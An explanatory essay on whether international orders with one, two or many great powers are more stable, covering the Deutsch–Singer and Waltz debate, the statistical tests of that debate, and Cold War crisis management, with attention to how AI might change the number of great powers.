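# Polarity and AI: are orders with one, two or many great powers more stable?

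## What a pole is and what stability means

In international relations, polarity means the number of great powers in the world. A world with one great power is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar, though some writers call a world with exactly three "tripolar". Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over which arrangement makes war least likely, and each has its defenders. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument because it may strengthen some states far more than others, which could change the number of great powers and make war more or less likely.

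People who disagree about how the number of great powers affects stability sometimes agree about the facts and differ only over what they mean by "great power" or "stable".

### Poles

A pole, or great power, is a state strong enough to compete seriously with the strongest state in the system, meaning the whole set of states that have to take one another into account. The strongest state is itself a pole, and another state can be one without being its equal or expecting to beat it. Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) quotes the definition of the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, which requires only that a state's armed forces could put up a serious fight against the world's strongest state in a full-scale war without nuclear weapons. Other scholars use different criteria. The historian Paul Kennedy required a great power to hold its own against any other nation. The political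 scientist Nuno Monteiro required it to be able to sustain political and military operations, without help, in at least one region beyond its own, and on a level similar to the strongest state's.

The number of poles can depend on how a pole is defined. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro classed China as a "major power", a state that could deter an American attack but could not project force abroad on anything like the American scale. By that definition, the United States was the only great power. A scholar who required only that a great power be able to put up a serious fight might have counted China as a second.

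*Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives a fuller definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and that excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might, and institutional competence. This excludes a rich country with modest armed forces, and a state that leads only in a single technology. A lead in AI would count only if it strengthened the state's economy, armed forces or government institutions.

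Strength in this sense is relative, so a state can stop being a pole without growing weaker if the leader pulls far enough ahead. Real distributions of power only approximate the pure types. Ikenberry and colleagues point out that even the Cold War, the standard example of bipolarity, was never perfectly bipolar. Analysts at the time debated whether the Soviet Union had the full set of capabilities. Different measures also give different answers about how large a share of the world's resources a state needs to count as a pole.

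Unipolarity differs from hegemony and empire because polarity describes how resources are distributed among states, while hegemony and empire describe who obeys whom. A unipolar world still has many legally equal states with no government above them, and the strongest state cannot dictate the foreign policy of all the others. Monteiro argues that if it could, it would be a hegemon and the system would no longer be unipolar in the ordinary sense. This difference matters for predictions that one country will "win" AI, because the winner might have no equal, or it might be a country that every other must obey.

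### Polarisation

Polarisation is the degree to which states have gathered into opposing alliances. It can be high or low whatever the number of poles, and the usual example is Europe in 1914. Lind names eight great powers for the early twentieth century, using a list on which historians and political scientists largely agree. Six were European (Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia), so Europe was multipolar. But Cartwright's *The Pre-WWI Alliance System* describes how the six had formed two alliances: the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia, and the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. People who call the Europe of 1914 "bipolar" are counting alliances instead of poles.

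Treaties can also overstate how polarised a continent is. Italy stayed neutral when the First World War began and joined the Entente in 1915. 1914-1918-online's *Alliance System 1914* (2019) stresses how unsure leaders were on the eve of the war that the alliances would hold when a member called for help.

Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) distinguishes "power" polarity, the distribution of strength, from "cluster" polarity, the pattern of friendship and hostility. On Wayman's reading, Europe passed through all four combinations of the two in little more than fifty years. Between the First World War and Hitler's rise, it had several strong states and no division into two camps. In the Second World War, it still had several strong states, but they fought in two coalitions. By the early 1950s, two opposing superpowers each led a tight bloc. By the early 1970s, the same two superpowers remained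 but the blocs had loosened, more visibly in trade than in the alliances themselves. Wayman counts a system as fully polarised only when very few states or none stand between the camps, so a country that stays on good terms with both sides lowers polarisation.

AI diplomacy in 2026 is an example of this. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works on AI supply chains, and China has inspired a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), Kazakhstan's AI minister travelled to Washington in June to join the American group and three weeks later went to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of the Chinese one. The US State Department has signalled that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantive part in a competing project. If countries like Kazakhstan had to choose, polarisation would rise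 but the number of poles would not change.

### Three meanings of stability

"Stability" has caused more confusion than "pole". Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose work set the terms of the debate, changed his definition of it several times, as Monteiro has traced. In 1964 Waltz called a system stable if it lasted and if adjustments within it were peaceful. By 1979 he had dropped peace and kept only duration. In 1993 he called the earlier mixing of peace with stability an error. In 1999 William Wohlforth, writing about American predominance after the Cold War, returned to the definition that included both duration and peace. Monteiro abandoned the word. The sentence "bipolar systems are stable" can therefore mean that they last, or that they last and stay peaceful, depending on who wrote it and when.

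Using a separate term for each meaning of stability is safer. *Durability* is how long a given number of poles lasts. A multipolar order can lose a pole and remain multipolar, so scholars are usually interested in the change from many poles to two, or from two to one.

*Great-power peace* is the absence of war between poles. The term excludes wars between a pole and a weaker state, and wars among weaker states, however many people die in them. A unipolar world has great-power peace by definition, because the only pole has no other pole to fight. The United States still fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq under unipolarity, and by Monteiro's count it was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended.

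*Crisis stability* concerns a much shorter period, the days or hours of a confrontation. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) sets out the mechanism. Suppose that each side's nuclear weapons can destroy some of the other's. Striking first then brings an advantage. Each government knows this and knows that its opponent does too, so the fear of a surprise attack becomes a reason to launch one. Two governments that would both prefer peace can go to war because one of them decides that waiting is riskier than attacking.

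Acton confines the term to the use of nuclear weapons. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a University of Maryland paper, defines it more broadly, as a condition in which the parties to a confrontation have no incentive to pre-empt or escalate by any means, and includes cyber threats. The broader definition suits AI better, since the first attack in a crisis over AI might target computer networks. Under either definition, stability depends on more than hardware. Cold War analysts built mathematical models of nuclear exchanges to find out whether attacking or waiting served each side better, but none of the models captured the bad advice, misperception and emotion that also push leaders towards a first strike.

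An order can have one of these properties and lack another.

- **Durability without great-power peace.** Ikenberry and colleagues report broad agreement that the world had four or more poles before 1945. That arrangement outlived the First World War, in which most of the poles fought one another. Austria-Hungary disappeared, and the world stayed multipolar for another quarter of a century.
- **Great-power peace without lasting durability.** From about 1950 there were two poles, and by the 1990s one of them had gone. The United States and the Soviet Union had not gone to war with each other, and the bipolar order ended all the same.
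- **Great-power peace without crisis stability.** Soviet war planning in the 1960s, Acton writes, rested exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, and early American plans leaned heavily on pre-emption too. Declassified Pentagon documents indicate that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert on 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The peace held, though each side had reason to fear the other's first move.

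Crisis stability does not guarantee peace either. Schelling never claimed that fear of surprise attack was the only cause of nuclear war, or even the main one, and a government may start a war over territory or ideology even when nobody fears a first strike.

Official statements often use the phrase "strategic stability". Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in arms talks with Russia, observed that people use it to mean three things: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and peaceful relations in general. Acton finds that American officials fairly consistently prefer the narrowest meaning, while Russian usage is much harder to define.

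### The vocabulary of AI

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer works through very large amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", until the results are good. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power that developers need to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Because chips and buildings are physical, outsiders can estimate a country's compute more easily than they can judge the quality of its research.

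An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and customers usually reach the model over the internet, so the developer, or a government with authority over it, can cut off their access.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), calls it hypothetical and notes that researchers disagree about whether present methods will lead to it. Fortune reports that the Trump administration now prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so official US statements about super intelligence may refer to systems already in use.

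### How AI could change the number of poles

The case that AI could add or remove poles is that it may affect many components of a state's strength at once. It may speed economic growth, if software can do work that now needs trained people, and a larger economy can pay for larger armed forces. It may change weapons, from cyberattacks to drones that choose their own targets. It may also change intelligence work, since a government that can sift satellite images and intercepted messages by machine might locate forces that a rival has hidden. People worry most that it may change research, including research on AI itself. If advanced models can help build better models, Segal writes, systems could improve themselves rapidly and the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could widen until the followers never catch up. But if useful models are cheap to copy and run, abilities that once belonged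 to a few rich states could spread to many.

One common claim is that AI is producing two poles. Segal describes the AI world as already bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. This is a count of leading AI countries, and it matches the number of great powers only if strength in AI carries over into other kinds of strength. Another common claim is that AI could produce a single pole. President Donald Trump expressed a version of this claim in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI, wins". It holds only if the winner gains a lead that rivals cannot close.

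The remaining claim is that AI could empower many actors. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent, and so bring about a multipolar AI world. A broader version of the claim includes actors other than states. Segal judges the largest technology companies comparable in power to countries in some respects. Small groups with capable models might also do harm that once required an army or a national laboratory. But a pole is a state, so neither a company nor a terrorist group can be one. AI could therefore give many more actors dangerous abilities, and raise the risk of war, without increasing the number of great powers.

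## Two powers or many: the argument tested on Europe, 1815 to 1945

From 1815 to 1945 Europe always had four or more great powers. In 1816 they were Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia. By the usual count, Europe's great powers fought one another in six wars over the period: the Crimean War of 1854–56, the war between France and Austria in 1859, Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the two world wars. Europe was multipolar during its long quiet stretches and during the two most destructive wars in its history, so the number of great powers cannot by itself explain when it was peaceful. Multipolarity might still have made Europe more warlike than a bipolar world would have been, and the modern argument about that began in 1964.

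The older view was that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers to many. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer called this one of the most widely accepted ideas in the study of the balance of power, and set out to explain why it should hold in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). In the same year, Kenneth Waltz argued that a system with two powers is more stable.

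### Deutsch and Singer: attention spread thin

Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential features and most of its members, and to avoid both domination by one state and large-scale war. For a single state, stability meant keeping its independence and territory with little risk of having to fight for survival.

The argument starts with the number of pairs of states. Each of N states can deal with N−1 others, and N(N−1) counts every pair twice, so there are N(N−1)/2 pairs. A government's attention to foreign affairs is limited by its ministers' time and the number of analysts in its intelligence services. If it divides that attention equally, each of the other states gets a share of 1/(N−1).

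| Great powers (N) | Pairs of powers, N(N−1)/2 | Share of attention for each other power, 1/(N−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

The share falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Going from two powers to three halves it, while going from five to eight lowers it by only eleven percentage points.

Deutsch and Singer then assumed that a state must give another some minimum share of its attention before it will move towards armed conflict with it. If the minimum is 20%, each power in a system of two, three or five can give every other power enough attention to fight it. In a system of eight, a power can give some of the others that much attention only by giving the rest less than 20% each.

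The argument depends on this threshold or something like it. If the risk of war within a pair were proportional to attention, the total risk would be the number of pairs multiplied by the share of attention, or N/2. Eight powers would then have four times the total risk of two. Adding powers makes the system safer only if the risk within each pair falls faster than attention does.

Divided attention should also slow arms races. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, had modelled an arms race as a loop in which each state's build-up provokes more building by its rival. A state with four rivals to watch responds less fully to any one of them, which weakens the loop.

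The growing number of pairs also makes permanent hatred less likely. With two powers, every dispute has the same two sides, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With five powers there are ten pairs, and a government's opponent on one issue may be its partner on another. States on tolerable terms with both sides can also mediate or offer a neutral place to talk, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. But Wayman points out that cross-cutting disputes can also add to the hostility in the system, because a state under pressure on one issue can inflame another to split the coalition against it.

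Deutsch and Singer concluded that even a multipolar system run on balance-of-power principles destroys itself over a long enough period. They pointed to Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still judged a tight bipolar system much less stable in both the short and the long run. They thought a move towards multipolarity in the 1960s might allow time to find a more dependable basis for world order, provided that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed or controlled. They acknowledged that their model left out radical changes in the number or effectiveness of weapons.

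### Waltz: two powers watching each other

Waltz agreed that more powers meant more divided attention, but thought that this made war more likely. He developed the argument in the 1964 article and in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and restated it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). There he starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Each state must provide for its own safety, and what it does to protect itself tends to make others less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. Anarchy explains why war keeps recurring, but not why any particular war occurs. It is the same whether there are two powers or eight, but how well governments notice and handle threats varies.

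Waltz argued that in a bipolar world nobody doubts who the threat is or who must deal with it. No region is too remote to matter, because each power tends to see a gain for the other as a loss for itself. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could dismiss the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among distant people of whom the British knew nothing, but President Harry Truman could not take that attitude to Korea in 1950. The same rivalry produces constant pressure and frequent crises, which Waltz thought a good sign. A crisis happens when one state resists a change that another is trying to make, so if interests clash without a crisis, perhaps nobody is resisting.

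Two powers far stronger than the rest also depend less on allies. A state can match a rival by building up its own strength, which is internal balancing, or by finding allies, which is external balancing. Among several powers of similar size, external balancing matters greatly, and each government has to guess who will side with whom. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about states' relative strength multiplies as their number grows, and that a coalition's cohesion is hard to estimate. Two dominant powers rely mainly on internal balancing, and each can judge the other's efforts more easily than it could judge a coalition's loyalty.

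Waltz's best illustration compares 1914 with 1956. Germany could not abandon Austria-Hungary in 1914 because it would have been left alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, they tried, like Austria-Hungary, to commit their main ally by acting first. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could risk this because they needed American protection much more than it needed theirs.

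Waltz's argument about trade is less familiar. States of continental size do a smaller share of their business abroad than Britain, France and Germany did in their heyday, and he thought this gave the two Cold War powers fewer occasions for dispute. Many liberals would expect the opposite, because they think trade gives states a reason to keep the peace.

Governments in a bipolar world typically overreact to threats, whereas in a multipolar world they miscalculate by overlooking a threat or assuming that others will deal with it. Waltz considered overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars, while miscalculation can let events escalate into a war between the great powers. This ranking makes sense if the aim is great-power peace, but it is much less reassuring for the countries where the limited wars take place.

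Two parts of the theory conflict. If losing a small ally hardly matters to a superpower, the superpower has little reason to intervene on that ally's behalf, let alone overreact. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, give priority to the first part, that small allies matter little, and argue that a superpower should commit resources to one only in proportion to what is at stake. They blame domestic politics and mistaken beliefs, more than bipolarity, for the cases where Cold War leaders went further. This makes the theory consistent, but it also means accepting that leaders in a bipolar world often do not behave as the theory recommends.

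Richard Rosecrance took a position between the two camps in 1966. According to Haas's *International Subsystems* (1970), Rosecrance thought that bipolarity brought many crises, brinkmanship and little chance of détente, and that it turned every international issue into a political contest. He thought multipolarity brought fewer arms races and less obsession with a single enemy, but more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. He therefore recommended "bi-multipolarity", an intermediate arrangement meant to combine the advantages of both. Wayman objects that this confuses the concentration of power with the pattern of alliances.

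### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Waltz's account of multipolarity covers two opposite failures. In *chain-ganging*, which he illustrated with 1914, states bind themselves so tightly to their allies that one reckless member drags the others into war. In *buck-passing*, which he illustrated with the slow response to Hitler in the 1930s, each state leaves resisting an aggressor to others. Christensen and Snyder argued that if multipolarity can make states do either too much or too little for their allies, knowing that a system is multipolar is not enough to predict which they will do.

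Their solution was to add beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage. When leaders think attack is easy, they expect an ally to collapse within weeks unless they help at once, so they promise support without conditions. When they think defence is strong, they expect the ally to hold out and the aggressor to wear itself down, so waiting seems safe and demands little of them. In a bipolar system neither problem should arise, since the two leading powers do not need small allies to survive and have nobody to pass the buck to.

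France and Russia before 1914 fit the first half of this well. Russia gave France lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and French leaders began to worry more about losing Russia than about being drawn into a Balkan war. In the Balkan crisis of 1912, Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also." The French war minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria.

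Russian thinking moved in the same direction. In 1910 Russian staff officers resisted French requests for an early attack on Germany, although they thought Germany would probably strike Russia first. After about 1911 they came to expect Germany to strike mainly at France. They feared that France would lose quickly and leave Germany free to turn east, whereas a Russia that wanted to pass the buck would have been relieved. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was fully mobilised, and it lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

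Britain, by comparison, had the Channel and a large navy to protect it. It delayed its commitment until the last moment and limited its first contribution to about four divisions. Christensen and Snyder treat this as support for their theory, because the power that felt safest behind its defences made the most conditional promises.

By the 1930s most leaders had concluded from the trenches that attacks fail. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold Germany for a long time, and hoped to intervene late and decisively. The fall of France in 1940 surprised him. When Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia in September 1938, attacking Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions would have occupied most of the German army, leaving only eight divisions to face France and giving France a seven-to-one advantage in the west. Germany's western fortifications were 5% complete. France did not fight then, and when it declared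 war over Poland a year later, Germany had 35 divisions in the west and the number of bunkers had risen from 517 to 11,283.

Leaders underestimated the strength of defence in 1914 and the strength of attack in the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder attribute these errors to people's habit of generalising from the last big war and to the preference for offensive plans in armies without civilian control. They reject the idea that ideology kept Paris and Moscow apart in the 1930s, because republican France had managed a close alliance with the autocratic tsar.

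Some of Christensen and Snyder's own evidence fits their argument poorly. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be slow and bloody, but told Chamberlain that a joint attack would certainly succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that French estimates of defensive strength often came from the wish to pass the buck, rather than producing it. They maintain that a real belief in defence underlay these estimates, and point to France's guarantee to Poland, which makes little sense for a government that only wanted to avoid casualties. The belief mattered, but in the French case it was partly an excuse for passing the buck.

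A belief in strong defences does not always end badly, either. In the 1880s each of Germany's possible opponents looked too well defended to conquer, and Germany attacked none of them. But in the 1930s Germany's opponents had more faith in defence than Hitler did, so they stayed behind their fortifications while he attacked isolated countries one at a time.

Whether attack has the advantage is a separate question from whether leaders believe it does. Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, finds that war seems to have been less frequent when attackers had the greater advantage, and describes the nineteenth century as extraordinarily peaceful. This counts against the simple view that easy conquest means more war, though it does not refute a theory about which alliance mistake states will make. The political scientist Jack Levy has warned that scholars have trouble measuring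 the advantage even with hindsight, and a general staff in the middle of an arms race will do no better.

### What the statistics found

When Singer and Deutsch published their article, Singer had already begun the data collection that grew into the Correlates of War project. The project records wars, alliances and national strength since 1816, and most statistical tests of polarity have used its data.

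In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a study of the great powers from 1820 to 1965. They measured how unequally the powers shared their combined capabilities, rather than sorting years into "bipolar" and "multipolar". Their index is the standard deviation of those shares divided by the largest value possible for that number of powers. It is zero when all the shares are equal and one when a single state has everything. They compared the index with the amount of war, measured in nation-months, so a war in which three states each fight for ten months counts as thirty.

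A more equal distribution of power went with less war in the nineteenth century, as the old balance-of-power theorists would expect, but with more war in the twentieth. The data have only one observation every five years, which makes about thirty in all and about fifteen for each century. The twentieth-century total of nation-months of war also depends heavily on the two world wars.

Wayman, working with updated data from the same project, tested the concentration of power and the pattern of alliances separately. For power, he called a year bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' capabilities. By that test, 34% of the years from 1815 to 1965 were multipolar, and 27% of the great powers' interstate wars began in them. That is slightly fewer than chance would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. The wars differed much more in size.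 Three-quarters of those that began in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small.

This result supports Waltz less than it appears to, because Wayman's cutoff classes about two-thirds of the period as bipolar, when only the twenty years after 1945 were bipolar in the ordinary sense. A Europe of five powers, two of which hold 51% of the total, is not the world Waltz described, in which two states can ignore the defection of any ally. The result shows that wars tended to be smaller when power was more concentrated, but it is much weaker evidence about a system with exactly two great powers.

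To measure alliances, Wayman counted a group of states as one bloc if every member had a defence pact with every other. He added the number of blocs to the number of great powers outside any bloc, then divided by the total number of great powers. With five powers, three of them in a bloc, the score is (1 + 2)/5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means there are no blocs. The scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of capabilities held by the top two powers, so knowing how concentrated power was in these years would not have helped anyone guess how tightly the great powers had allied.

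The link between alliances and war also differed between the two centuries. In the twentieth, the amount of war tended to fall as blocs loosened, with a correlation of −0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation. In the nineteenth, blocs tended to break up before wars. Wayman suggests that governments that saw a war coming left their alliances to keep their options open, though the data could not test this. If he is right, fear of war was changing the alliances, and a correlation between the two cannot show that loose alliances caused the fighting.

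Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reached a different result in 1975. He counted the clusters of allies among all states, including small ones, and used the formula N(N−1)/2 to calculate the number of pairs of clusters. In the twentieth century, more pairs were associated with more war over the next five years (a correlation of 0.32), and the correlation was stronger for a recent increase in pairs (0.52). Deutsch and Singer had predicted the opposite from the same formula.

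Wayman doubts that the measure captures what matters. In 1960 it gave a cluster of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO, and including that cluster raised the number of clusters from ten to eleven and the number of pairs from 45 to 55. The measure also rises as colonies become independent. It ranks the 1950s among the four most multipolar decades it covers, but by Wayman's count of great-power alliances they were the most bipolar decade since Napoleon. Wayman's count is the better test of a theory about great powers because it covers only their alliances.

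The tests disagree on whether bipolarity makes wars bigger. Haas concluded in 1970 that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars", whereas Wayman found that wars under bipolarity were, if anything, more frequent and smaller. Wayman suspects that Haas sorted past systems into two categories by impression, without deciding whether the labels referred to strength or to alliances. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a Stimson Center review of the debate for American policymakers, concluded that wars are more common under multipolarity but are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers.

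Some of these disagreements are about what to count. Counting outbreaks of war gives the seven-week war of 1866 the same weight as the First World War, while counting nation-months lets a few enormous wars decide the result. Including civil wars brings in conflicts outside Waltz's theory, which is about how great-power rivalry is managed. Scholars who define "stability" differently are also testing different claims.

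Researchers can disagree even about how to classify a single year. According to the Stimson Center, one study classified the world of 1919 as unipolar, another as multipolar with power evenly spread, and a third as multipolar with power unevenly spread. Better coding would help, but it would not add cases. Most known systems have been multipolar, so every general claim about bipolarity rests on a few examples, above all the Cold War.

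### When each argument holds

Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on alignments staying loose. The six European great powers of 1914 made fifteen pairs, but once they formed two camps of three, only nine of those pairs were between opposite camps. Each government could concentrate on one opposing bloc, much as in a two-power system. The attention threshold matters less once allies have made firm promises, because a state can enter a war over a place it had barely noticed if its ally is already fighting there. The argument also assumes that war starts only after sustained hostility, so a new weapon that made a quick attack attractive would weaken it, as their caveat about weapons implies.

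For Waltz, the gap between the top two powers and everyone else matters more than the number two. If a third state's defection could decide a war, the top two have to court it, and the uncertainties of multipolarity return. Stability also requires each of the two to watch the other closely, respond with some restraint and keep limited wars limited. Dale Copeland would add the condition that neither expects a steep decline. Even if all these conditions held during the Cold War, both superpowers could also retaliate after a nuclear attack, so their caution may have owed as much to nuclear weapons as to bipolarity.

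The two arguments are compatible if each holds under its own conditions. Wayman suggests that the safest combination would be two powers well ahead of the rest, with loose alliances and many states that maintain relations with both. His correlations fit this suggestion for the twentieth century, but only half of it for the nineteenth.

Christensen and Snyder's prediction depends on Europe's checkerboard geography, in which a state's neighbour is its enemy and the neighbour's other neighbour is its friend. Armies had to cross land, and an ally on the far side of Germany could force it to fight on two fronts. The prediction is harder to apply where navies and air forces matter more than armies. Nuclear weapons might also make each great power safe enough to need no such ally. But Christensen and Snyder allow that states with small, vulnerable arsenals could still have to depend on a larger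 nuclear power, and could then drag it into a war or be left to fight alone.

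## Two superpowers: the United States and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1991

The Cold War is the main example of a world with two great powers and no war between them. The United States and the Soviet Union came out of the Second World War far stronger than any other state. They divided Europe between them and competed for influence almost everywhere else until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. From 1949 both had nuclear weapons. They never fought each other openly, although Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea in the early 1950s and neither government publicised it.

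For the first seventeen years, the two governments had few agreed ways to keep their rivalry from becoming a war. They set up most of these safeguards after October 1962, when a dispute over Soviet missiles in Cuba nearly led to war.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews the scholarship on his motives and judges two to be the most important. Khrushchev wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow the year before, and to narrow the American lead in long-range weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and crews needed several hours to fuel them. It also had more than 500 shorter-range missiles, and moving some of them to Cuba would double or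 triple the number of warheads that could hit the United States.

President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them on 28 October. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The day before the settlement, both leaders came close to losing control of their own forces. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory on a flight to the North Pole, and Soviet fighters chased it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of the heightened alert, according to HistoryNet. According to the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the US Air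 Force was following the chase by intercepting Soviet air-defense messages but did not immediately tell the defense secretary, Robert McNamara.

The Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, was in even more danger. American ships had been dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. When it came up that night to charge its batteries, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, faced searchlights, low-flying aircraft and cannon fire. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, later said that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below immediately because a signalling officer was blocking the ladder. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down.

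The National Security Archive (2022) notes that neither Ketov nor the others who confirmed the order saw the exchange between the two men. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account, in 1997, he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived and then treated the encounter as war. Exactly what Savitsky ordered is therefore uncertain, but he had a nuclear weapon aboard and good reason to think he was under attack.

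Kennedy also knew less about Cuba than he thought. Soviet nuclear warheads were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range battlefield weapons, which Kennedy's advisers had not imagined might be there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The American military chiefs were recommending an invasion, and their troops could have faced those weapons on the beaches.

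Only a handful of White House aides knew about the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, so few officials learned how much compromise had mattered. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* points out that the US security agencies reviewed the crisis without that information and concluded that American power had forced the Soviets to back down.

### Second-strike forces and arms limits

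Fear of a surprise attack can push a government to strike first, and this fear had some basis. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, Kennedy and senior White House officials briefly considered proposals for a limited nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*).

To deter a first strike, both countries built a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. They put missiles in hardened underground silos and in submarines, and the Soviet navy kept its missile submarines in defended waters near home, called bastions. An attacker then had to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once to prevent retaliation. A second-strike capability deters attack only while methods of finding hidden weapons improve slowly enough for the other side to adapt, and while surviving crews can still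 receive orders.

Missile defences threatened to undermine nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900. The remaining 100 are still enough to deter the attacker, unless the attacker can shoot most of them down. Even a mediocre defence can therefore make a first strike more tempting, and the other country will probably respond by building more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. Nationwide defences needed very large radars that took years to build, so each government could expect a long warning if the other cheated.

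A companion agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which negotiators could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries began fitting missiles with several warheads, and their arsenals kept growing.

### Verification

For decades the Soviet government refused to admit foreign inspectors, so arms limits had to wait until each side could check on the other from outside. Early reconnaissance satellites helped show that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, though many Americans in the late 1950s had believed that the Soviet Union had more. Under the 1972 agreements, each country could use its satellites and other "national technical means" to verify the other's compliance, and neither could interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide what they were meant to detect.

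Satellites are good at finding silos, submarine yards and bomber bases, but much worse at finding small objects. Spy planes had already shown the same weakness when they failed to detect warheads in Cuba. When the two countries abolished a class of ground-launched missiles in 1987, many of them mobile, they added on-site inspections and stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in each country. This required each government to declare where its missiles were and let its rival's officials in.

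### The hotline

During the crisis, American officials needed more than twelve hours to receive and translate one long message from Khrushchev (Maranzani 2013, *In Case of Emergency*). At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which reflected Soviet policy.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) routed the cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language.

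The hotline let the leaders exchange messages faster, but it did not always ease tension. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). Johnson offered reassurances about Israel, and Kosygin complained that events contradicted them. Kosygin then threatened military action, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. A hotline helps when both leaders want to end a crisis and can control the forces they are discussing. The line was not built to survive a large nuclear war.

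### Rules at sea

American and Soviet warships followed each other constantly, and captains sometimes harassed the other side for practice or out of bravado. Either side could mistake a mock attack for a real one. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks and shining searchlights on a ship's bridge, and required standard signals. Naval staffs negotiated it in just two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the talks taking place largely out of the public eye.

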